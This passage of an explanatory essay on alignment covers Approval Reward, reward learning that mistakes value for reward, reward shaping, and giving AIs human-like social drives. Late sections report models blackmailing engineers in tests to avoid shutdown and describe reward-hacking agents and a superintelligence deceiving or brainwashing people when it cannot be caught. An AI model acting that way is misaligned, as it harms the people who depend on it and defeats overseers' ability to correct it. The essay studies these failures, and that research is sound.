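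Byrnes also thinks sociopaths have little or no Approval Reward, so they should show less of a division between owned and disowned desires. When a commenter asked what sociopaths' reflective desires are like, he first said he did not know, but by May 2026 he thought his model could explain them. The psychology news site PsyPost describes a study in which more callous people were less likely to define themselves by their close relationships, which loosely fits his account. However, people who scored higher on boldness, another psychopathic trait, were more likely to see themselves as independent individuals, so psychopathic traits do not consistently go with a weak sense of self. The study is also only indirect evidence, because it concerned how people describe themselves rather than which desires they want to have.

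Another commenter complained that Approval Reward can explain almost anything. Byrnes uses it to explain how someone saves for a car, since they feel proud of saving long before they can drive it. It can even explain a rebel who defies everyone around them, since the rebel may be imagining the approval of a dead hero. To test the theory, researchers would have to find out whom people admire before asking which desires they endorse. Wentworth and Lorell's account is similarly flexible, since a person can dismiss any reward that does not fit by calling it a faulty signal.

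### Whether an origin in approval discredits a value

Someone who accepts Byrnes's account may wonder whether to keep trusting what they endorse. Dale and Saad illustrate the general form of this worry with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, and one species of baobab is native there. But you have lost your justification for it, because the pill would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.

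For Approval Reward, the worry would be that people endorse honesty because those they admire approve of it, and would endorse it whether or not it was good. How much this matters depends on what would make an endorsement correct.

If reflective endorsement is supposed to match moral facts that are independent of what anyone thinks, the worry about where it comes from is serious. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection had a large influence on people's values and that knowing such facts would not have helped anyone to reproduce, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values matched them. A drive to please one's friends seems no more likely to produce a match, unless the friends have some independent access to the facts. Street concluded that moral facts depend on people's attitudes. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette. Nobody thinks that tracing table manners to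 people's attitudes shows that the manners are mistaken, because those attitudes determine what good manners are. Likewise, if a person's values are whatever they endorse, there is no separate fact that their endorsement could fail to match.

In the middle case, which Wentworth and Lorell describe, feelings are evidence about a person's own values. Pride might then be as easy to explain away as disgust at larvae, since people would feel proud of whatever their friends admired. For Wentworth, whether a feeling counts as evidence of a value depends on what triggers it. Byrnes had described a 12-year-old girl who loves crop tops with giant sweatpants because older teenagers and celebrities wear them, and who would be insulted to hear that she was only copying. Wentworth replied that the style is truly one of her values if it appeals to her in itself, but not if she mostly feels anxious or wants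 people to like her. The distinction is reasonable, but on Byrnes's account the girl would find it very hard to draw, because imagined approval is part of what makes the clothes appealing.

Byrnes's account discredits one common reason for trusting endorsement, the idea that urges come from human nature and desires from reason. He reports hearing this from a funder of AI safety work. If Byrnes is right, both come from innate drives, and endorsed desires mostly come from a different drive than urges do. This also weakens Watson's suggestion that valuing has authority because its source differs from that of desire. Watson could reply that valuing gets its authority from the part judgment plays, whatever motivates people to judge.

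Urges and endorsed desires both originate in innate drives, so that origin is no reason to favour urges. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes says that if there is no true morality, this gives nobody a reason to sit down rather than seek justice for the oppressed. People still have to decide what to do, and they can base that decision only on their own motivations.

Knowing where an endorsement came from can still help someone decide whether to keep it. A commenter on *Human Values ≠ Goodness* objected that Wentworth's account cannot distinguish a heroin addict who hates his addiction from a gay man who hates his attraction to men. Both feel a strong pull towards something their society condemns, and both wish they did not. If Byrnes's account relies only on approval, it also seems to treat them alike, because each man disapproves of his own desire.

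But Byrnes recognizes that wants about wants can also come from means-end reasoning, which agents indifferent to approval would use, and this distinguishes the two men's cases. Suppose both moved to a place where nobody minded what they did, and came to care what their new neighbours thought. The gay man might well stop wishing to be different, since only other people's hostility had made his attraction an obstacle to other things he wanted. The addict would probably still want to quit, because heroin would still damage his health, use up his money and keep him apart from his children.

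## What human choices reveal: reward or expected future reward

An addict might turn down heroin because of the harm it would do him, while someone else turns it down simply because they dislike it. An observer who saw only the refusals could not tell the two people apart. Many value-learning systems have the same problem because they rely on *reward learning*, which means fitting a reward function to people's choices or ratings. People choose things partly for their own sake and partly for what they expect to follow, so the fitted function may mix what a person wants with what they think will lead to it.

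### From choices to a reward function

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible under a given reward function, while *inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make it optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented three methods for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They also pointed out that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, which is still a problem. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal.

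Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s, as Rawat and Rust explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to capture how travellers weigh traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery. The fitted function improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

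A perfect optimizer would usually make the same choice whenever it faced the same options, but people don't. Economists tend to assume that a person has passing reasons the observer can't see, while many machine learning researchers build in a preference for some randomness. Rawat and Rust show that both assumptions can lead to the same formula, in which better options are more likely but never certain. It takes a simple form, the *logistic model*, when people compare two things, such as two short clips of a robot or two answers from a chatbot:

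$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

In this model, the probability that a person prefers A to B depends on the difference between the options' total rewards, R(A) and R(B). The probability is 50% if the totals are equal, 73% if A's is 1 point higher, and 90% if A's is 2.2 points higher. Training adjusts the reward function to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this model is also the basic one for training language models on human preferences.

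The formula cannot separate the strength of a person's preferences from the noise in their choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, note that doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every difference in reward. If the noise doubled, someone who picks the better option 90% of the time would pick it only 75% of the time, even though their preference for it would be just as strong.

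A more serious problem is that R(A) totals only the rewards within clip A in the version of the model that Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized in 2017. The model therefore treats people as if they ignored everything that might happen after the clip ends.

### Alice's vegetables

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that watches a woman called Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, in which case eating them is a *terminal goal*, something she wants for itself. Or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, which makes eating them an *instrumental goal*, a means to something else. The assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

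The logistic model cannot tell these cases apart. For example, one Alice might get 2 points of pleasure from vegetables and 1 from ice cream, and never think about her health. Another might get −2 from vegetables and 3 from ice cream, but expect 4 points of later benefit from the vegetables and 2 points of later harm from the ice cream. Vegetables lead by one point for both women, so both choose them 73% of the time. Watching them make this choice for a year would not show which woman was which, but changing their options could. If they were offered ice cream that both believed to be as healthy as broccoli, only the second would switch to it.

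Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, build expectations like the second Alice's into a model of how people compare clips. On their account, a person gives each clip the score

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

The sum is the total reward during the clip. The last term is the person's value estimate for the state in which the clip ends, and it may be mistaken. Someone comparing two clips of chess games may therefore pick the one in which White captures a queen, even though they only want White to win. Christiano and colleagues had already seen signs of this in 2017, when their learned reward functions assigned reward to events that people merely expected to lead to something good.

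### How a little value can spoil a reward function

Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward function *conflates* reward and value if it is a blend of the two. More exactly, the learned function r̂ has to satisfy

$$c\,\hat r+k=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*$$

Here r is the reward function that expresses the person's terminal goals, and V* gives the value of each state to an agent that acts optimally. The degree of conflation, β, is above 0 and at most 1. The constants c > 0 and k allow for a change of scale or starting point, which does not affect which policy is best.

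Marklund and colleagues use an example with only three states to show that this mistake can be harmful. A machine that gets reward for the steps people consider useful will not necessarily follow those steps to where people want it to go.

In the *common* state, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to leave has a 0.01 chance per step of reaching the *instrumental* state, where the reward is −1. There it can stay or move on to the *terminal* state, where the reward is 20. After one step at the terminal state, it goes back to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step, with no discounting.

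The right policy is to move on whenever possible. The agent then spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 over an average round of 102 steps, which is 19/102, or about 0.19, per step.

Now suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it gives the instrumental state +1 instead of −1. A round then appears to earn 21.

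| Policy | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 21/102 ≈ 0.21 | 19/102 ≈ 0.19 |
| Reach the instrumental state and stay | 1 | −1 |

A machine that maximizes the learned reward will stay at the instrumental state forever. Its true average reward will then be −1, the lowest of any policy, so an error of 2 points in one state is enough to make it choose the worst policy.

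Conflation can produce almost exactly this error. The instrumental state is one step from the terminal state, so its value is nearly as high. If the common state's value is 0, the instrumental state's is about 18.6 and the terminal state's about 19.8. A blend of 90% reward and 10% value gives the instrumental state 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6, or just under 1. With these numbers, the machine still behaves correctly at 5% conflation but starts to prefer staying above about 6%.

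Theorem 1 generalizes the example. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximizes the learned reward earns −1 per step if the terminal reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. At 1% conflation, for example, a terminal reward of 120 and a chance of 0.001 would suffice. A designer therefore can't assume that a small degree of conflation is safe in every environment, though the theorem doesn't imply that it is disastrous in every environment either.

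Marklund and colleagues think two features make an environment vulnerable. The agent can only rarely visit some high-reward states, and it can visit some states with high value but below-average reward as often as it likes. Many human goals fit this description. For example, a student can graduate only once but can keep preparing for exams indefinitely.

### Why comparing choices produces conflation

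Theorem 2 shows how an ordinary method of reward learning can produce the worst case, in which β is 1. Suppose a person compares pairs of single transitions from the same state, one to state x and the other to state y. If the person scores the transitions as Marklund and Van Roy suggest, the reward for the starting state is the same in both scores and cancels out, so the choice depends only on V(x) − V(y).

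The learning algorithm has no term for the future, so it attributes the whole difference to reward. With unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward function equals the person's value estimate plus a constant.

In the three-state example, a person choosing between "stay at the instrumental state" and "move on to the terminal state" would see a difference in value of about 1.2, so they would move on about 77% of the time. The algorithm would therefore estimate that the states' rewards differ by 1.2, when they actually differ by 21, and would rate staying at the instrumental state as almost as good as reaching the terminal one. When the chance of leaving the common state is 0.01, this error leads to the worst policy for any terminal reward above about 1.01. Longer clips contain more information about actual reward, so the algorithm learns a mixture of reward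 and value from them.

The proof assumes that people know the true value of every state and choose according to a particular formula, which no real person does exactly. Marklund and colleagues admit that their definition of conflation is probably too strict to apply outside simple examples, since real learned reward functions are unlikely to be an exact blend of this kind. The theorems show that a mechanism exists, but whether it matters in practice is an empirical question.

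Marklund and colleagues' best evidence comes from a 2018 study in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues used learned reward functions to train agents on Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned function rewarded reaching the top rung, presumably because people thought the agent was doing well when it got there. The trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent kept moving back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. Marklund and colleagues think this was a different error, in which the function rewarded almost catching the suspect.

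They also describe a more consequential example of the problem. Therapists treat obsessive-compulsive disorder partly by asking patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, perhaps for a minute at first and then for longer. An AI therapist trained on professionals' choices between transcripts might get reward for each short success. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the system would get the most reward by prompting one-minute successes forever. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the company would presumably notice and correct this, but the system might then keep prompting some other step towards a cure. Even a machine whose only task was to shut itself down might stay on if it got reward for each step towards shutting down.

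### Rewarding progress safely

Engineers often add rewards for progress, because an agent rewarded only at the end may take a very long time to learn anything. This practice, called *reward shaping*, can go wrong in the same way. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving closer to its destination, and the cyclist learned to ride in circles.

A year later Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell found a safe way to do it, which they set out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds the following bonus whenever the agent goes from s to s′:

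$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

They proved that this bonus never changes which policy is optimal, whatever potentials the designer picks. They also proved that the designer can't guarantee this for any other kind of added reward without knowing more about the environment.

The potential can even be the value function, so the agent can use the same information that caused the trouble in the three-state example. With no discounting, the agent gains 18.6 for moving from the common state to the instrumental state, gains 1.2 for moving on to the terminal state, and loses 19.8 for returning to the common state. These add up to zero, so a complete round still earns 19. Staying at the instrumental state brings a bonus of 18.6 − 18.6 = 0, so each step there still gives a reward of −1. Adding the value of a state directly to its reward instead gives the agent an extra 18.6 for every step it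 spends there. The cyclist's designers made a similar mistake when they rewarded approaching the destination without an equal penalty for moving away.

### Advantage mistaken for reward

If people's choices reflect the future and most methods of reward learning ignore it, it is puzzling that those methods work as well as they do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation. They argue that people judge clips mainly by the quality of the decisions in them. The relevant quantity is the *optimal advantage* of an action, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available:

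$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. At the instrumental state in the earlier example, moving on has an advantage of 0 and staying has an advantage of about −1.2.

Suppose an agent in a maze loses 1 point for each step until it gets out. In one clip it takes two steps towards the exit, and in another it takes two steps away. The agent loses 2 points in both clips, so a model that counts only the rewards within a clip predicts that people will be indifferent. But the agent that went the wrong way has wasted four steps, since it has to come back. If people judge by advantage, they should prefer the clip where the agent heads for the exit about 98% of the time, which is surely closer to what people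 would do. In earlier experiments with human participants, Knox and colleagues found that the advantage model fitted people's preferences better.

A method that assumes people count only the rewards within a clip will then learn the advantage function and treat it as a reward function. Knox and colleagues prove that this does no harm if the learned advantage is exact. The best action in every state has a reward of 0 and any other action has less, so the agent never needs to take a worse action now to gain something later, and can act well by considering only the immediate reward. In their simulations, agents also learned faster from an approximate advantage function than from the true reward.

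This result seems to conflict with that of Marklund and colleagues, because both groups assume that people look ahead. Their models predict the same preferences between two clips that begin in the same state, if the environment has no chance events. The results differ because the learned reward in the three-state example depends only on the state, so it can represent a promising position only by giving the agent reward for being there. Knox and colleagues let the reward depend on the action as well, so it can penalize an agent that reaches a promising position and then fails to take advantage of it.

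The zero point of approximate advantages is undetermined if every comparison is between clips of equal length, because adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted choices. In a task that can end, the zero point affects whether the agent finishes. If the agent can go round some loop with a positive total reward, it will never finish, and if every loop has a negative total, it will finish even when it should continue.

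Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs in small simulated worlds. They compared agents that treated the learned advantage as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and the total reward around the best loop correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. The problem was less severe when the training clips included steps after the end of the task, which carry zero reward and help set the zero point. But they warn that learned reward functions still often contain an arbitrary bias towards finishing the task or continuing it.

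Their explanation also covers the language models of the time, including ChatGPT and Llama 2. Developers fitted a reward function to people's comparisons of answers, then trained the model to produce the answer with the highest score, as if the conversation ended there. This is correct if the score is an advantage, but makes little sense if it is a reward that adds up over a conversation. Because training treats each answer separately, such a model also can't gain from staying at an instrumental goal. A system that collected the same learned reward over a long series of actions would not have this protection.

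### When the world changes

A reward function is useful partly because it can apply in circumstances that nobody has observed. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little to show how people would respond to a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe how economists used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate what they want, then calculated what the same people would do under other taxes. The economists concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would make most people better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce emissions. This calculation assumes that changing the taxes changes what people buy but not what they want from a car.

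Value estimates are less portable because they depend on how the world works as well as on what a person wants. If the second Alice learned that vegetables had no effect on her health, she would value eating them far less, but her dislike of their taste and her wish to be healthy would stay the same.

The advantage function has the same weakness, even when it produces perfect behaviour in the original environment. Suppose someone swaps the agent's two buttons in the three-state example, so that the "move on" button makes it stay and the "stay" button makes it move on. An agent with the true reward function could learn the new controls and go back to earning 0.19 per step. In the common state, an agent with the old advantage function as its reward would still get 0 for pressing the old "move on" button and a negative reward for pressing the other one, so it would never leave that state.

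Potential-based shaping is also vulnerable to changes in the environment if the learning system stores the bonus as part of an action's reward, because the stored bonus reflects where the action used to lead. Rawat and Rust show that reward functions differing only in such bonuses produce the same behaviour in the original environment but can produce different behaviour in a new one.

They give an extreme case of a reward function that fits perfectly but explains nothing. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that people take it, the model reproduces any set of observed choices exactly. In the standard model this logarithm is a version of the advantage, so the economists' warning and Knox and colleagues' result concern the same confusion. A good fit to past choices is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned what people want.

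### Separating goals from beliefs

Since choices depend on both goals and beliefs, one remedy is to estimate both together. Marklund and Van Roy fit a reward function and a value function to the same comparisons. They tested this on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could go out through a wall and come back in on the opposite side, and so valued all the corners highly. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from each person's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

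It needed fewer when both clips in a pair ended in the same state. The person then expects the same future after either clip, so their choice depends only on the difference in reward. For Alice, this would mean asking which food she would rather eat if her health would be the same afterwards. This question is much harder to ask about a career or a marriage than about lunch, because people may have no clear idea of what they would want with all the consequences held fixed.

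The simulated people chose exactly as the method assumed. Marklund and Van Roy show that the method still works if people ignore the future completely, because it can set every value estimate to zero. But if people judge clips by advantage and are wrong about the environment, the method can recover the wrong goals.

Another approach is to watch the same person in different environments. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing someone in two environments can determine their reward function up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different effects in each. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a general framework for working out which ambiguities can be resolved with data from several tasks. The healthy ice cream example is an informal version of this approach. The proof requires the person's reward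 function to stay the same in both environments, but someone who moves to a new country may gradually come to want new things.

Researchers can also assume a person's goal and infer their beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study that estimated what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. The researchers could do this because they could reasonably assume that the players wanted to win. Such an assumption is seldom available in value learning, where the aim is to discover what the person wants.

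Beliefs also change as people learn, which can make early choices misleading. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, drop the usual assumption that the person already acts almost optimally and study an observer who watches someone start badly and improve with experience. They prove that particular methods can infer the person's reward function with guaranteed accuracy for some kinds of learner, and that no such guarantee is possible in other settings. An assistant that saw Alice's first attempts at a healthy diet would face this problem, since some of her early choices would reflect bad advice.

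Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a list of named values, learn a separate reward function for each, and estimate how much weight each person gives them. They tested the method in simulations of firefighting and of route choice in a road network based on Shanghai's. In the route simulation, correlations between the values made the weights harder to learn. The result is easier to inspect than a single score. But a large weight on safety could belong to a driver who cares about safety for its own sake or to one worried about the cost of repairs, so naming the values does not show whether a person holds them as ends or as means.

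All these methods supplement plain observation with a model of how people choose, a controlled comparison or a second environment. Mindermann and Armstrong's result on irrational agents implies that some such addition is necessary.

### Ends that began as means

The true reward r in these theorems stands for whatever the person wants for its own sake, which need not be the reward signal in the brain. Confusing the two would make a good method do harm. For example, r includes running for a runner who began for the praise and came to love running itself. If r meant innate reward instead, running may appear only in the runner's value estimates, and a system that removed those estimates would remove running too.

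Conflating means with ends is a mistake only relative to a particular set of ends, which the mathematics takes as given. If the goal is evolutionary fitness, the desire for water in Singh, Lewis and Barto's simulated agents treats a means as an end, and so do the human desires for food and play, yet nobody concludes that people are mistaken to enjoy playing.

Choices also don't show whether a person endorses the desires behind them. A system that perfectly separated the smoker's ends from their means might find a strong desire for nicotine and a strong desire to stay healthy, but this would not establish that the smoker wants to be rid of the desire for nicotine. *The Specification Trap* (2025) similarly argues that people's rankings of language models' answers record what they clicked in a particular context, and that predicting those clicks does not require knowing what people ought to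 want.

Choices are even harder to interpret when they come from many annotators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that pooled comparisons do not yield a neutral "human preference". The single score they produce depends partly on whom the developers asked and how they combined the answers.

Even for Alice alone, the assistant might find her terminal goals and still not know what to do. Suppose it discovers that she loves ice cream and eats vegetables only for her health, so it finds her an ice cream that is just as healthy. She might be delighted, or she might have been trying for months to lose her taste for sweet things. She would have chosen vegetables in either case, so the assistant couldn't tell which was true from that choice.

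## How the choice of target changes alignment methods

A record of Alice's lunches isn't enough to tell an assistant whether she would like to lose her taste for sweet things. The assistant could scan her brain, ask her what she wants, or wait to see what she regrets. Where her values reside determines which of these methods it should rely on.

The choice of target also depends on what the designers want to build. Some want a value learner, which can serve people's values even if its own workings are quite unlike a person's. Others want to give an AI motives like ours, so that it cares about people somewhat as they care about each other. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. An AI could know exactly what people want without caring about them, like a con artist, or care about them but be badly wrong about what they want, as a devoted parent can be about a child.

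### Reading reward from the brain

A value learner that identified values with innate reward would need a record of the reward signal. Researchers know most about dopamine, but dopamine seems to carry the prediction error δ rather than reward. To recover the reward, an observer would have to rearrange the formula for δ:

$$r=\delta+V(s)-\gamma V(s')$$

When the rat from the light-and-lever example eats after many trials, δ is 0, so a machine that treated dopamine as reward would calculate that eating brings none. If the machine also had the rat's value estimates, 1 just before eating and 0 afterwards, it would correctly calculate the reward as 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. So it has to measure the rat's value estimates as well as its dopamine, and it also needs the rat's discount rate.

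Errors in measuring those estimates would be hard to notice. An error that depends only on the state has the same effect as a potential-based bonus, so the inferred reward function could fit everything the rat did and still make wrong predictions once someone rearranged the cage.

Human brains are harder to read. The usual scanners track blood flow over seconds, and each point in the image covers hundreds of thousands of neurons, but many innate drives seem to depend on small groups of cells deep in the brain. Recordings also cover only the situations a person has been in. An alternative would be to work out the rules from the brain's wiring. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes suggests that a complete map of the connections in a human brain, plus a great deal of interpretation, might yield a full model of human emotions, but no such map exists.

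A machine that overcame these obstacles would have identified what the brain rewards. If it then tried to maximize that reward, it would have good reason to offer a stronger current to the patient with the electrode in her thalamus.

### Human social drives for a machine

Byrnes's main proposal in that essay is to give an AI human-like motives, so it doesn't require measuring anyone's reward function. He imagines that researchers have built an AI that learns as a brain does but lies and cheats to get whatever its reward function favours. They ask him what reward function to write instead. He starts from human drives because they sometimes produce compassion and honesty.

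He would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward but omit Schadenfreude Reward, which makes people want their enemies to suffer, and Provocation Reward, which makes people want to pick fights with their enemies. In his proposed circuit, all four depend on the setting that runs from friend to enemy, so programmers could remove the two hostile rewards by fixing that setting at "friend". He also sees no use for drives such as play, loneliness and lust.

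An AI without spite could still stand up to a bully, because it could plan and would sympathize with the victims. But the circuit works by briefly simulating how another person feels, and an AI that has never felt spite might simulate a spiteful person badly. So Byrnes says the AI may need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

The AI would also need concepts of human emotions that its reward circuit could find. It could have such emotions itself and learn to recognize them in others, as people do. Alternatively, it could form the concepts by watching huge amounts of video, and programmers could then search for them inside the network. Byrnes leans towards the second approach. Ordinary software that detects faces and voices could tell the AI when it was dealing with a person. Sympathy might develop from video alone, but Approval Reward would require live people who react to what the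 AI does. The programmers could choose whom the AI admired, which parents can't do for a teenager.

Sympathy by itself would be dangerous. An AI that wanted only for people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, or even replace humanity with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes expects Approval Reward to prevent this by making the AI proud of respecting people's preferences.

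The two drives would have to be in balance. Byrnes argues that extremely strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should matter without taking over. That is probably true, but even a moderate influence could push the AI in a bad direction. An AI that wanted bliss and also followed social norms might, for example, shift the norms a little each year until they permitted the heroin drips. Byrnes replies that an AI with foresight would notice what it was doing and, if it took pride in respecting people, would object. He thinks this failure is possible but not inevitable, and he doesn't know what the right balance is.

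### Errors about who counts

An AI with sympathy also needs to detect what to feel it for. It would care no more about people its detectors missed than most people care about bacteria, and it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if the detectors fired too readily.

People make both mistakes, and the limits of whom they care about shift. Someone who regards bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post or seeing friends do so. A faithful copy of the human mechanism would also include the temptation to decide that a sufferer doesn't count when caring about it would be inconvenient.

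Byrnes is inclined to tune the AI to care about people and not animals. It would then treat animals well to the extent that people wanted it to, which he says they mostly do when it requires no sacrifice. Treating farm animals well does require some sacrifice, so the AI might leave their treatment about as it is now. Anyone who thinks animals matter for their own sake will see this as building a mistake into the AI from the start.

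### When nobody can catch it

Much human decency might depend on the chance of getting caught. Byrnes presents this worry as an argument between an imagined pessimist and optimist. The pessimist notes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out and feels ashamed. A superintelligent AI could make plans in which discovery was practically inconceivable, so nothing would hold it back. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into being its fans, then alter their brains to make them capable of adoring it more. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation only among people of roughly equal power.

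The optimist answers that people also behave well before audiences that can't reward or punish them. Someone may want to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character without having any reason to brainwash the cartoon character. Byrnes also hates the idea of being caught in a lie, even when the other person wouldn't mind, but annoying people hardly bothers him if he is confident that he's right. He concludes that he mainly cares about being honest and correct, not about what people think of him.

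The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as evidence that power need not corrupt. Lee led Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Some would dispute the example because Lee's government detained political opponents without trial. Even if the example holds, Lee still depended on other people, which a superintelligence might not.

Byrnes thinks that motives of this kind can survive extreme power but don't arise automatically. It matters how the AI comes to take pride in a virtue. A man might become a proud wine connoisseur because people he admires love wine, or because he loves wine and comes to admire others who do. An AI that started with people to admire would probably learn to *seem* honest before it learned to be honest, because the other person reacts to how it comes across. Byrnes therefore prefers to start with a desire, giving the AI an innate dislike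 of confusion in the hope that this would grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth.

His favourite plan is to have such an AI study the dangers of superintelligence and tell people what their options are. He describes the AI as a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" and admits that it resembles him. He writes that he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse. He is still unsure how people's liking for clarity turns into a scruple about honesty. Nobody has tested any of these ideas in a machine, so they are best read as a research programme.

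### Whether safe motives have to be human

Joe Carlsmith doubts that an AI needs human-like motives to be safe. In an essay responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he accepts that current training methods may produce AIs with very strange motives, and that if a powerful AI pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could, the result would be almost worthless to people. But he thinks nobody should be trying to build an AI that pursues long-term goals this way.

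Carlsmith wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to deceive people, to resist shutdown or to seize power. This requires an attitude towards certain actions, and that attitude can be imperfect in many ways without causing disaster. He compares it to software that recognizes cats in photographs. The software may use features no human would use and fail on images designed to fool it, but still be reliable enough for practical purposes. An AI's aversion to seizing power could likewise rest on concepts no human has, provided that it holds whenever the AI has the chance to seize power.

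One analysis breaks an AI's decision to go rogue into several parts: how content it is with the best permitted option, how averse it is to the forbidden ones, how much it fears failing, and how much it wants power. On this view, strange long-term goals are dangerous mainly because they make power more attractive. Designers can try to prevent such goals, and they can also work on the other parts.

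Carlsmith concedes that strange motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict in new situations. An AI with some long-term goals might also find a harmful plan that its scruples happened not to cover. He calls relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives "extremely dangerous", and thinks that if people have to do it, they should stop as soon as they can.

Carlsmith and Byrnes both want an AI with scruples about how it acts, and differ mainly in the kind of machine they have in mind. Carlsmith is thinking of language models, which learn what "honesty" means from human text before anyone trains them to be honest. Byrnes is thinking of a machine whose motives all come from its reward function, and he sees no way to give it scruples except through something like Approval Reward. If the most powerful AIs continue to start from human text, Carlsmith's reply seems right, and copying human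 drives is optional. Byrnes is also more sceptical about instruction-following as a goal, because he expects that a machine that wants people to find it helpful will tell them what they like to hear.

### Copying what people do and praise

Learned values show up in what people write, choose and praise, so methods that target them have by far the most data. The simplest method is imitation. A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of human text, which teaches it about people and gives it some human-like habits. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that this encouraged researchers because it had been unclear how a system like AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, would ever pick up human values. The safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says that models trained on text understand those values "fairly innately".

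But people also write about many things they don't value. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models largely to gaps in their safety training, nearly all of which was chat conversations without tools. When the model acted on its own, it apparently fell back on what it had learned about AIs from human writing, including science fiction in which they turn on people. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

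To check this explanation, the researchers trained a model on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of new stories in which AIs behave well. Misbehaviour fell significantly, even though the stories weren't written around blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. The model therefore seems to have copied a villain that people had imagined but never wanted anyone to build.

Human feedback can correct such behaviour if raters see it and mark it down. But a reward function fitted to their ratings reproduces their mistakes, and it may mix what they want with what they expect to lead to it. It can also fail in situations that the raters never judged. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude's preference model, which scores answers in place of human raters, to select training examples for the blackmail problem. This worked less well than simply checking that the assistant had resisted temptation.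 They think the preference model was a poor measure of good behaviour in such situations.

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* proposes training AI on the brain activity that produces human ratings, as well as on ordinary training data. Everything a person observably does, A(t), is a projection of everything their brain does, B(t), and the projection loses information. A scanner records an approximation of B(t), called B\*(t), which might recover some of that information. Because brain recordings are scarce and expensive, the proposal reserves them for particular steps in training. One proposed method that would combine them with ordinary data is "reinforcement learning from human brain".

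The extra information could be useful, since a rater who picks the more flattering of two answers might show signs of doubt that the click doesn't record. But B(t) also contains any prejudice that a rater noticed and set aside before choosing the fairer answer. People's actions have at least passed through their self-control, while earlier brain signals may not have. Brain data could therefore be a worse guide than behavior for a designer who wants to know what people endorse.

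### An AI that changes what it measures

All these methods assume that a person's preferences exist before the person interacts with the machine. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that this interaction helps to form them. The paper describes preferences as layered, from momentary urges through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values, and collects research showing that these layers change.

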